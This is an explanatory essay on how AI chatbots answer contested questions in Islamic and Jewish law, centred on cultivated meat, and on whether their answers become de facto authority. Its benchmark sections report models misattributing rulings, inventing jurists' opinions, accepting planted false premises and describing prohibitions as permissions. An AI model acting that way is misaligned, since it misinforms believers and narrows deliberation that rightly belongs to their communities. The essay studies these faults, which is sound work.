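# AI answers as de facto authority in communities that are still deliberating

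## How communities settle their own questions, and why AI answers first

People ask AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude about religious law and morality, and the models answer even when the person's own community has not settled the question. Muslim and Jewish communities have long-established procedures for deciding whether a new practice is allowed, and these can take years, while a model replies in seconds. If people come to follow such replies and cite them as settling the matter, the model has become a *de facto authority*, a source that people treat as having decided a question even though no one appointed it.

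Both communities have recently had to apply their procedures to the new question of whether an observant Muslim or Jew may eat meat grown from animal cells.

### Who may rule, and for whom

A *fatwa* is an answer to a question of religious law from a qualified Islamic scholar, called a *mufti*. *Digital Mediation and Fatwa Authority in Contemporary Islam* (Atallah, 2026) lists the classical requirements for a mufti: mastery of the legal sources and of the methods for reasoning from them, upright character, sound judgement, and a close knowledge of how the people asking live. According to the old manuals, a mufti should also be reluctant to speak where another scholar can answer, and should deliberate thoroughly once the duty to answer is unavoidable. Unlike a judge's verdict, which binds the parties, a fatwa is normally advisory, and the person who receives it is free to consult another mufti.

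Many countries now give the work of issuing fatwas to a committee. In Singapore, the mufti chairs the Fatwa Committee of MUIS, the state's Islamic Religious Council. MUIS's *Fatwa Lab Symposium* describes religious scholars working through new medical questions with geneticists and fertility doctors.

A *psak* is a rabbi's ruling in Jewish law for the person who asked. It binds that person more strongly than a fatwa does, because under a Talmudic rule, someone told by one sage that something is forbidden may not ask another in the hope of hearing that it is permitted. A neighbour with a different rabbi is not bound by the ruling. Neither Sunni Islam nor rabbinic Judaism has a supreme court, and the rabbis whose rulings others seek out, called *posekim* ("deciders"), have that standing because of their reputation.

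Two people can ask the same question and rightly get different answers, sometimes because the askers themselves differ. In an early report, a man asks Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet Muhammad and a celebrated jurist, whether a murderer can repent. Ibn Abbas said no. When his students protested that he had always taught the opposite, he explained that the man looked angry and seemed to be planning a killing. Answers also often differ between *schools of law*, the established traditions of Islamic legal reasoning, such as the Hanafi and the Maliki. The Shafi'i school, which most Singaporean Muslims follow, regards insects as unclean. Singapore's committee nonetheless permitted insect protein in January 2023, and MUIS's *From Lab to Table* (2024) explains that it drew on scholars outside that school.

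Both traditions also have ways of living with permanent disagreement. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet, a judge who reasons carefully receives two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong. The Talmud declares the opposing teachings of the houses of Hillel and Shammai both to be "the words of the living God", but follows Hillel in practice. So "the scholars differ" can be a final answer, though an outsider could easily mistake it for a sign that the question still needs to be settled.

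### Is meat grown from cells halal or kosher?

To make cultivated meat, a company takes cells from an animal, feeds them nutrients in a tank and harvests the tissue about two to eight weeks later. The first such burger appeared in 2013 at a cost of $325,000, and by the end of 2025 more than 140 companies were working on cultivated meat, seafood or their ingredients, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026). No classical text mentions cultivated meat, but both laws address flesh taken from a living animal, and a company can easily take its starting cells from one.

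Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, ruled on 26 September 2021 that eating cell-based meat is forbidden. NU Online's *2021 NU Munas decides cell-based meat forbidden to be consumed* (2021) reports that the organisation's scholars reasoned that a part separated from a living animal has the status of carrion, and that meat grown from a cell inherits the cell's status. They also objected to the blood serum and gelatin used in the process, and were not convinced that anything in the process turned an impure substance into a pure one.

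Singapore's committee reached the opposite conclusion on 3 February 2024. The state had approved the sale of cultivated chicken in 2020, and the committee then read the scientific literature, consulted regulators, companies and scientists, and visited a factory before ruling. MUIS's *Fatwa on cultivated meat* (2024) sets three conditions: the cells come from an animal that Muslims may eat, every ingredient is halal, and the product is clean and non-toxic. The committee's reasons were preserving life, protecting the environment, and the maxim that beneficial things are permissible until someone shows otherwise. It left individual Muslims to decide whether to eat the meat. The fatwa is not a halal certificate. According to FoodNavigator-Asia's *Not halal just yet* (2024), MUIS said in February 2024 that producers must still meet "more rigorous" requirements. For certification, MUIS's booklet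 also requires that the cells come from an animal already slaughtered according to Islamic law, which is not among the fatwa's three conditions.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists attached to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, met in Doha in May 2025 and also allowed cultivated meat, on conditions that include expert supervision of the whole process. The English text of its *Shari'ah Ruling on the Consumption and Marketing of Cultivated Meat* (2025) appears to accept cells from a living animal of a lawful species, which Nahdlatul Ulama had ruled out. The Sun's *Jakim to discuss cultivated meat status with Int'l Islamic Fiqh Academy* reported that Malaysia's national committee had held back its own fatwa to consult the Academy first. The committee met in September 2025, and its permission became public that December. Green Queen's *Cultivated Meat Can Be Halal,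 Declares Malaysia's Islamic Authority* reports that the permission requires cells from slaughtered animals. So even bodies that permit cultivated meat seem to disagree on whether the cells may come from a living animal, which decides whether a particular steak qualifies.

Rabbis too have argued over the living animal, and also over whether the product counts as meat. Jewish law forbids eating meat with dairy, but a food that is *pareve* (neither meat nor dairy) can go into a cheeseburger.

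In November 2017, the Conservative movement, one of the large American Jewish denominations, adopted *Kashrut of Cultured Meat* (Nevins, 2017) as its position. The paper accepts cells from a living animal, partly because only traces of the original cells remain in the food, but it treats the result as meat. In March 2022, a group of Israeli rabbis published a paper declaring meat from pre-embryonic cells pareve (neither meat nor dairy). They declined to decide on cells from living animals, writing "We will not rule in that matter" (translated in Israel Hayom's *Kosher cheeseburgers?*, 2022). Aryeh Stern, a former chief rabbi of Jerusalem, signed the paper but dissented on cooking the product with dairy.

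In January 2023 David Lau, then Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, gave an 11-page ruling to Aleph Farms, a company that grows beef from cells. He found its product kosher and pareve, with limits. Gross's *Kosher cheeseburgers?* describes them. If the company sells the product as real meat and makes it look and smell like meat, nobody may eat it with dairy. The ruling also covers only this company's product, and only while the production method stays the same.

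Menachem Genack, who runs the kosher division of the Orthodox Union, the world's largest kosher certifier, disagrees with Lau. In an interview in Jewish Action's *High Steaks* (summer 2024), he says he put the question to many posekim and got different answers. Asher Weiss holds that whatever looks like meat and has all its characteristics is meat. Hershel Schachter holds that it is meat only by rabbinic decree, like poultry. Others called it pareve. The Orthodox Union took the strict position and also requires slaughter before cells are extracted. It has certified one chicken product, from the Israeli firm SuperMeat, because the cells come from fertilized eggs and so require no slaughter. Jewish News' *Orthodox Union certifies Israeli brand of lab-grown meat as kosher* reported that the agency had decided to label this chicken as meat, but in his later interview Genack described the agency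 as still undecided between meat and pareve.

These differences will soon matter to diners in Singapore. Aleph Farms won approval in August 2026 to sell its steak there and plans a restaurant launch in 2027 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*). Lau had cleared the company's beef because it grew from embryonic cells, and he regards an embryo as a separate being from its mother. According to the MUIS booklet, a cow's embryo is part of its mother, so eating any of it depends on the mother's slaughter. If Aleph Farms still starts from embryos, Muslim diners in Singapore will have to ask about the same embryonic origin that made the beef acceptable to Lau. In November 2026, FoodNavigator still listed halal compliance among the industry's open questions.

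### Why the model gets there first

Suppose someone types "is lab-grown meat halal?" and nothing else. A mufti could ask where the person lives, which school they follow and which product they mean, refer them to a colleague, or say that the committee is still working on it. A model can do these things too, if its developer has trained it to. A model's *default answer* is what it says on a contested question when the user has given no tradition, school or other instruction. A default answer based on counting the religious bodies on each side would be "yes, under conditions", which reflects the count accurately but is poor guidance for someone who follows Nahdlatul Ulama.

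AI answers first largely because people start asking about a product when it makes the news, before scholars have finished deliberating. Singapore issued its fatwa more than three years after the first approved sale, so someone who asked a chatbot in 2023 got a reply before there was a ruling. Atallah argues that the immediacy of digital communication strains the deliberative character of juristic reasoning, though the article is a conceptual study without survey data. A model's silence also differs from a scholar's, because a mufti who holds back leaves others free to speak, while a developer who makes a model hold back decides how it will respond to everyone who asks.

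That decision is an *interim policy*, a developer's rule for how a model should answer or act while a community has not yet decided. The rule might be to list the rival views, to decline to answer, or to give the majority view with a warning. If no one has written such a rule, the model still has a default answer, which is whatever its training happened to produce.

### Raz on when an authority is legitimate

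Following someone else's answer can be sensible. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard account of when it is. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (Himma, 2007) sums up his theory in three claims.

The *dependence thesis* is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Raz's example is an arbitrator. Two people disputing a contract want the arbitrator to decide based on what they promised and paid, not on the arbitrator's own convenience.

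Under the *normal justification thesis*, someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by working things out yourself. A patient on several medicines does better to follow the pharmacist's instructions than to guess how the drugs interact. A professor of pharmacology may not, so the pharmacist can have authority over the patient but not the professor.

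According to the *pre-emption thesis*, an authoritative directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. For example, a cook whose rabbi has ruled that cultivated beef is meat leaves out the cheese, without weighing the ruling against the arguments that the beef is pareve. Raz's defence is that the rabbi has already weighed those arguments, so adding the ruling to them would count them twice. Suppose the cook alone would judge correctly 7 times in 10 and the rabbi 9 times in 10. A cook who always defers is right 9 times in 10, but one who defers only when they agree is right just 7 times in 10, because she is always acting on her own judgment.

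Critics have mostly attacked the normal justification thesis. Himma's complaint, stated in the paper's title, is that being cleverer than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities. Raz later added the condition that getting the answer right on the question at hand must matter more than deciding for oneself. A community still working out its own law might well say that this condition isn't met.

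A more basic difficulty in applying the test to an AI model is that the 7 and the 9 depend on an answer key. For cultivated meat, scholars are still arguing about what the key should be, and a model's answer of "permissible" scores well by the Fiqh Academy's reasoning and badly by Nahdlatul Ulama's. A model could still be very reliable about who ruled what, and when.

### Telling people what to do and telling them what is true

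That kind of reliability concerns belief, and Raz was writing mainly about action. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended his account to belief. On her version, I may adopt another's belief if I conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own reflection than working the matter out myself. Even a thermometer or a GPS unit is an authority in this thin sense, which doesn't include a right to direct anyone's actions.

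Zagzebski keeps the pre-emption thesis for belief, but other philosophers disagree. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), objects to the idea that a rational person should replace all their earlier reasons with the fact that an authority believes something. His objection has some force in religious study, where students want to understand why the meat takes the status of the cell and would gain little from the verdict alone.

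A model's reply about cultivated meat can mix the two kinds of authority in one sentence, such as "The Fiqh Academy permitted it in 2025, so you may eat it." The first half is a factual claim that readers can check, but the second is guidance on what to do, and it assumes a position on slaughter without stating it.

An answer *informs* a deliberation when people weigh it along with their other reasons, and *pre-empts* the deliberation when they accept it instead of weighing those reasons. The same AI summary of five rulings can inform a halal committee that goes on to argue about them, or pre-empt the deliberation if the committee reads it and moves to the next item. Pre-emption is not bad in itself, since people go to a rabbi precisely so that they can stop weighing. It becomes a problem when the source has no standing in the community and no way to identify who is asking.

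The suspected feedback loop starts when a model gives a default answer to an open question and people rely on it. Some of them cite it in an argument at home or in a study circle, as if it had settled the question. Fewer people then take the question to a scholar, a shift many clerics object to, and the range of readings that the community holds and practises narrows. Its members' later writing reflects this narrower range, and developers train the next model on that writing, so the next model gives the same default answer more firmly. Researchers have built a formal model of this feedback.

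## What AI models answer when a tradition is divided

When a developer has written no rule for a contested question, the model's default answer results from choices the developer made for other reasons, starting with what text to train the model on.

### Where a default answer comes from

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, so what it can report about religious law depends on which books someone has scanned or translated and how often websites repeat each ruling. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) found this material uneven when collecting legal works to test AI models. The larger Sunni schools have many digitised books, but works by Shi'i jurists and by the Zahiris, a small literalist school, are harder to find in machine-readable form. The final collection of 38 books has eight Maliki works and two Zahiri ones.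 AI companies presumably draw on the same uneven supply.

The next stage is *post-training*, in which people or other models compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. If the raters prefer answers that sound moderate and helpful, the model will tend to sound that way about yoga too, even if no rater saw a question about it. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that most Islamic chatbots aim for a single fluent, coherent response, which tends to make a real disagreement among jurists look like a consensus. There is little direct evidence about this stage because companies rarely publish the ratings.

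A product's developer can then add a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A halal-food app could instruct its model to follow Singapore's Fatwa Committee, and its users would get the committee's answers without having asked for them. Researchers often leave the system prompt empty, so their results may not match what people see in an app.

The language of the question also matters. FiqhQA tests knowledge of Sunni rules on worship. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-4o got 46% of it right in English but only 28% in Arabic, which the classical jurists mostly wrote in.

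Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and their answers then depend heavily on which pages come up. Jana (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, asked ChatGPT what Egypt's official fatwa body had ruled on yoga. ChatGPT cited a news article, a Reddit thread and Wikipedia, but not the body's own website.

When someone types "is lab-grown meat halal?" in English, these influences probably all favor a conditional yes. The permissive rulings from Singapore and Doha have official English texts, and raters might well like that kind of answer. A prohibition that scholars worked out in Indonesian is at a disadvantage. This is a guess, though, and the published measurements cover other questions.

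### Four different faults

An AI model's answer to a question that divides a tradition can contain an *error*, such as saying that Nahdlatul Ulama permits cultivated meat. It can *favor one school*, which becomes clear when the model's answers to many questions consistently match, for example, the Hanbali position. It can *leave the tradition out*, as when a devout person asks how to make amends to a brother and gets only a therapist's advice. Or it can give *one verdict* where several are legitimate.

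Giving a single verdict is different from favoring one school. A model that picked a school at random for each question would favor none of them overall, but each person would still receive one ruling with no hint that others exist.

### Errors in reporting the law

Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 718 test items from their 38 books, which span seven schools and about 1,200 years, and gave them in English to nine models from 2025. The items generally come with the name of a book, its author and its school, so the right answer is whatever that book contains. The test therefore measures error and can't detect whether a model takes sides between schools. OpenAI's o3 model graded the answers, and two specialists in Islamic law who independently graded 140 of them agreed well with each other and with o3.

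When the models saw a few worked examples first, GPT-5 scored highest, at 68%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 66%. Both figures are averages across 13 tasks weighted equally, so a task with five items counts as much as one with 267. Going by the task scores, GPT-5 got 553 of the 718 items right, or 77%. Much of the gap between 68% and 77% comes from one large, easy task, in which the model only has to state whether a named book covers a given topic.

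| What the model has to do | Items | GPT-5 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| State whether a book covers a topic | 267 | 94% | 91% |
| Explain the reason behind a rule | 63 | 78% | 75% |
| Compare two rules | 21 | 57% | 43% |
| List the conditions for a contract or act | 34 | 47% | 38% |
| Name the jurist an author cites (attribution) | 83 | 47% | 35% |

The attribution task bears most directly on divided questions, because a model needs the same skill to tell a user who holds which view. In a typical item, the model must say whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion on contracts to manufacture goods and, if so, whose. Models often detected that the author had cited somebody but got the name wrong. Both leading models did worse on this task than on any of the other 12.

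The test covers seven schools but contains very little about how a model handles a dispute between them. Its comparison task seems to be mostly about rules rather than schools. In the published example, the model must state whether the conditions for trading gold for gold differ from those for trading gold for silver. Another task covers disagreements between schools, but it has only five items, and its published example is a disagreement within one school, between Abu Hanifa and his student Abu Yusuf.

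The models rarely declined to answer. GPT-5 declined one item out of 718. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 27, just under 4%, and 22 of those were attribution items. On attribution items, Claude invented or misattributed something in 24% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-5. Claude was also right less often, so its caution prevented some correct answers.

Elmahjub and colleagues also planted false premises in 51 of the items, for example by describing a well-known Hanafi book as a major Maliki work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four, GPT-5 accepted nine, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, accepted 44. A layperson who has confused two schools could easily become more confident in the mistake after consulting such a model.

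All these scores depend on an answer key, which is hard to write. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), which introduced FiqhQA, notes that *wajib* ("obligatory") has a technical meaning in the Hanafi school that it lacks in others, so the same word can be right for one school and misleading for another.

### The yoga test

Some Muslim jurists forbid yoga because of its Hindu origins, and others allow it as exercise. Jana collected 14 published fatwas on yoga and in June 2025 asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) what each scholar or institution had ruled. Jana counted six correct answers and eight wrong ones, all of which described the ruling as more permissive than it was.

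Five of the eight are plain mistakes. ChatGPT answered that the preacher Assim al-Hakeem permits yoga, but linked to the video in which he forbids it. It answered that Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid, who supervises the website Islam Q&A, had never addressed yoga by name, and inferred that he would allow a secular version. His prohibition has more than 345,000 views, so online popularity evidently doesn't guarantee that a ruling will appear in the answer. For a Zambian institute's position, ChatGPT cited a fatwa about cupping, a traditional treatment, and concluded that yoga was fine for medical conditions. It also answered that one body in Pakistan and one in South Africa had no fatwa on yoga, and guessed that they would permit it, although both have published prohibitions.

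The other three are arguable. By Jana's own summaries, the Egyptian body objects to the word "yoga" but not to the movements, Malaysia's national council objects to yoga with religious elements, and IslamWeb, a Qatari site, says yoga without them may be permissible. ChatGPT described all three as allowing purely physical yoga. This description omits important reservations but hardly reverses the rulings.

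The lean toward permission remains even without those three. Seven of the 14 sources forbid yoga outright, and ChatGPT reported five of those seven as permitting it. It reported all four of the clearest conditional permissions correctly. A model that answered "fine as exercise, not as worship" whenever it lacked the actual ruling would produce nearly this pattern. So although Jana's questions were about attribution, the mistakes suggest what GPT-4o answers by default. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) similarly found that ChatGPT and Gemini more often settled on conditional permission.

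Jana tested only one model on one topic and asked every question in a single session, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. A test on a practice that most scholars permit and a few forbid might not show the same lean.

### Siding with a school, or with a religion

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 800 Arabic questions between December 2025 and March 2026 to see whether they favor one of the four main Sunni schools. Each question has four answers, each correct according to one school, and doesn't mention any school. The schools differ, for instance, on whether praying the five daily prayers in congregation is a duty on each individual (Hanbali), a duty on the community as a whole (Shafi'i) or merely recommended (Maliki). The model has to reply with one letter. A model with no preference would choose each school's answer about 25% of the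 time.

Gemini 3 Flash split its answers almost evenly among the schools. GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic gave the Hanafi answer 32 to 33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Hanafi lean reflects training data from the Gulf. This is puzzling because Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali.

The paper's statistics are puzzling too. It reports that, after a correction for testing 26 models at once, only Claude Opus 4.5 shows a significant lean, with a chi-squared value (a measure of distance from an even split) of 16. But if GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer to 35.6% of 800 questions, its value would be at least 48. One of these two results must be wrong, unless GPT-5.1 gave far fewer usable answers than the other models. The safest reading is that leans exist and vary from model to model.

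This kind of balance would do little for the person asking. A model that gave one school's ruling per question, choosing equally among the four Sunni schools, would give a Maliki user another school's ruling three times out of four.

Models also favor some religions over others. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (May 2026) tested 20 models in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They wrote to each model as a lifelong member of one group who felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. The study covered 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. One of them, the Latter-day Saints, owns Brigham Young University, where most of the team works. The groups made 182 ordered pairs, because moving from Sunni Islam to Catholicism and the reverse are separate questions. GPT-5.4 rated all 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 replies,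 its ratings closely matched those of six people.

For each religion, call a model's average rating *J* when the user wants to join and *L* when the user wants to leave. *R* is the number of religions, Σ means adding up over all of them, and the midpoint of the scale is 4. The study defines:

Supportiveness = (1/*R*) × Σ (*J* + *L* − 8)

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × Σ |*J* − *L*|

Supportiveness is positive if the model generally encourages people to switch and negative if it discourages them. Asymmetry is zero if the model treats joining and leaving alike for every religion.

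An invented case with only two religions, P and Q, shows how Supportiveness and Asymmetry differ. A model's reply to someone moving from Q to P scores 6, and its reply to someone moving from P to Q scores 3. For P, *J* = 6 and *L* = 3, and for Q, *J* = 3 and *L* = 6. For both religions, Supportiveness is *J* + *L* − 8 = 1 and Asymmetry is |*J* − *L*| = 3. If both replies had scored 6, the model would have encouraged both conversions equally, with a Supportiveness of 4 and an Asymmetry of 0.

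All 20 real models showed some asymmetry. All were more encouraging about joining the Catholic Church than about leaving it, and more encouraging about leaving Jehovah's Witnesses than about joining. The models differed on Buddhism, with GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 leaning against it and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaning towards it. On average, Anthropic's models discouraged switching, while all the others encouraged it. Grok 4.20 had by far the highest Asymmetry.

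The choice of model, alone or in combination with the religions involved, explained about 36% of the variation in ratings. Israelsen and colleagues infer that post-training plays a large part, since they doubt that raw training text could make the models differ so much. That's plausible, but companies also train on different text, and the study can't separate the two causes.

An asymmetry isn't necessarily a fault. Some religions don't seek converts, and some demand much more of their members than others do, so a thoughtful human adviser might also respond differently to the two directions. The researchers accept this and avoid calling their result bias.

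### Leaving religion out

The same research consortium also tested whether models bring up religion when nobody has mentioned it. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 everyday questions about topics such as forgiveness, marriage and addiction to 27 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An answer was supposed to count if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The average score was 0.084, or about one answer in twelve.

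That number overstates how rarely models mention religion in general. The researchers began with 343 questions and asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect a religious element in the answer. They then kept the 150 questions with the largest gap between people's expectations and the models' behaviour. Across the whole set, the typical expectation was only "maybe".

Some of the scoring is also debatable. GPT-5.4's answer that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old counts as an omission because it contains no creation narrative. Its answer to a question about making up for past mistakes scored zero even though it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper is also inconsistent about whether models mention religion more or less often when the topic is grief. It still seems safe to conclude that the models rarely mention religion unprompted on questions where many Americans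 would half expect it.

Such answers can still affect a community's argument. If a woman asks whether she must forgive her brother and the reply draws only on psychology, it takes no side among the rabbis, but she may well consider the question settled without having heard any of their reasons. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models, and suspect that no one chose the secular default.

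### Which faults do better models remove?

Better models make fewer errors. On Abdelaal and colleagues' full test of Islamic knowledge, accuracy rose from 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 94% for Gemini 3 Flash. On Elmahjub and colleagues' test, it rose from 31% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 68% for GPT-5. But the gains are uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91% on sayings of the Prophet but 73% on law.

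Models also take sides less as they improve, but this trend is less reliable. Across the 26 models in Abdelaal and colleagues' test, the more accurate ones tended to split their choices more evenly (a correlation of −0.38), but Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked eighth in accuracy, still split its choices unevenly. In the study of religious switching, every model showed some asymmetry, including the newest.

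There is little sign that more capable models omit less. Most of the 27 models that Wingate and colleagues tested, old and new, scored close to 0.1, though Grok 4.20 was a notable exception. This makes sense because a model that can explain repentance in Judaism in detail may still never mention it unless its training encouraged it to.

None of these studies measured how often a model gives one verdict when it is free to give several. Abdelaal and colleagues allowed only a single letter as an answer, Elmahjub and colleagues marked responses against a single reference answer, and Jana asked about one ruling at a time. A more accurate model could lay out all four schools' positions, but it would not necessarily do so. Fewer errors might even make a lone verdict harder to challenge, since a Maliki reader has much less reason to suspect a genuine Hanbali ruling with a correct citation than a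 garbled one.

Only the studies of religious switching and omission include models from the spring of 2026, the newest in these tests. For Islamic law, the latest results are for models from the winter of 2025–26, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. None of the tests covers a model from late 2026, and today's error rates are probably lower. Abdelaal and colleagues run a public leaderboard where newer models can be evaluated on the same test.

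### When the user names a school

How a model answers after someone writes "I'm Maliki" may matter more in practice than its default answer, but these studies provide little evidence about it. Some of the other questions in Abdelaal and colleagues' test do name a school. On those tagged with one of the four schools, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87 to 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 70 to 79%, and a recurring mistake across models was to give a different school's ruling from the one requested. But choosing among four options is easier than composing an answer, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model still follows the person's school five messages later or mentions that Maliki scholars disagree among themselves.

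There is indirect evidence that stating a religion changes a model's answer. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) examined AI-generated financial advice about buying shares, a house or life insurance. When the client and the adviser shared a stated religion, explicit religious bias appeared in 24 of 27 cases. When only the adviser had a stated religion, it affected the advice in 21 of 27. Models may therefore respond to a religious label even when the person would rather they didn't.

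Naming a school also helps only to the extent that the model can answer accurately for that school. On FiqhQA, GPT-4o answered 56% of Hanafi questions correctly but 37% of Maliki ones, so a Maliki user who stated their school would still have received more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which was given a different and easier test, did about equally well on all four schools.

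## How an AI answer comes to be cited as authority

A default answer affects a community only if people act on it or repeat it. Researchers have studied how people privately rely on such answers mostly by showing volunteers advice about other people's moral dilemmas. The evidence on how people repeat them comes mostly from X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can bring a chatbot into a public argument.

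### Do people follow a chatbot's moral advice?

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers of each kind. Each of 1,851 US residents then read one answer and judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. About half the participants read that the advice came from an AI chatbot, and the rest that it came from a moral adviser.

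The advice shifted people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority. With ChatGPT named as the source, the shift had a z-score of 5.4 for the bridge and 3.8 for the switch. A z-score beyond about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a human adviser instead made little difference. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without any advice. Many must have been wrong, because the judgments they said they would have made still differed depending on which answer they had read.

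These results cover only 767 of the 1,851 participants. As announced in advance, the researchers dropped anyone who could not say afterwards who had given the advice and what it was. This can skew the comparison, for instance if people tend to forget advice they disagree with. But Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two more studies with 1,925 people and also found that ChatGPT's advice changed decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice hardly changed some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to sway, whether by an expert or an AI, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. A scrupulous believer who worries about accidentally breaking a religious law might well be in this group, though Ikeda's studies weren't about religion.

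It isn't clear that any of this is pre-emption, in which a verdict replaces a person's own reasons. ChatGPT's answers came with arguments, and a reader who finds an argument convincing is still weighing reasons. Krügel and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people readily followed moral advice from an algorithm that offered no arguments, which looks more like deference. An experiment could distinguish deference from persuasion by giving people the same verdict with and without the reasons. It also seems odd to say that the 80% deferred to an authority, since they thought the conclusion was their own.

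### Rated above an expert

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The New York Times as "The Ethicist". *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

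GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of the older GPT-4. They also showed GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. In a pilot study, laypeople, business students and a small panel of experts chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing which was which. They picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts, who included clergy, picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were so few of them that this could easily be chance.

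The main study divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI, and 72.6% preferred the human. Another group read both pieces of advice with their sources named, and 53.2% preferred Appiah's. The last group read the same advice without the names, and 46.3% preferred Appiah's. Meincke and colleagues interpret the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% as resistance to AI advice fading once people see how good it is. That may be right, but the first group said whom they would want to hear from, while the second said which text would be more useful to the reader who had written in. The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner, and it suggests that the AI label lowers preference for the AI's advice by about seven points.

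*A moral Turing test* (2026) also found that participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed a person had written, whoever had really written them. So people who say they don't want moral advice from a machine may still accept it when they read it, and more so if nobody tells them where it came from, as often happens when a friend passes on an answer. But people can rate advice highly without changing what they eat or whom they marry because of it.

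### Robot preachers and religious users

The best-known religious experiments suggest the opposite. Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), began at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where an android called Mindar gives sermons. They paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each to fill in a survey and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Among those who had heard Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human preacher. The visitors had chosen which preacher to hear, though, and only 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the others. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief.

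The second study was an experiment in a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot or a human gave the same sermon on randomly chosen days. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot rated the preacher 1.15 points less credible on a five-point scale, donated less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple than those who heard the human. In a third study, 274 people, mostly Christians, read a sermon online that they believed either an AI or a preacher had written, though one of the researchers had written it. Those who thought it came from an AI expected to feel less committed to their religion if they heard it at their place of worship (5.4 on a ten-point scale, against 6.4 for those who thought it came from a preacher).

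These experiments are good evidence about preaching, but I would not expect them to carry over neatly to questions of law.

The credibility scale measured whether participants thought the preacher believed the sermon and was a good religious role model. Someone who wants to know whether a soup mix is kosher may not care about either. The studies are also old. The temple visits took place during the pandemic and the online study before ChatGPT's release, so few participants can have had much practice asking a chatbot for advice. By August 2026, AI-generated religious teachers had audiences in the millions, according to *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026).

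Religious Americans seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans do. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 US adults in March 2025 and another 347 that September. The main question was "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). People who prayed and attended services more often gave higher answers, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation.

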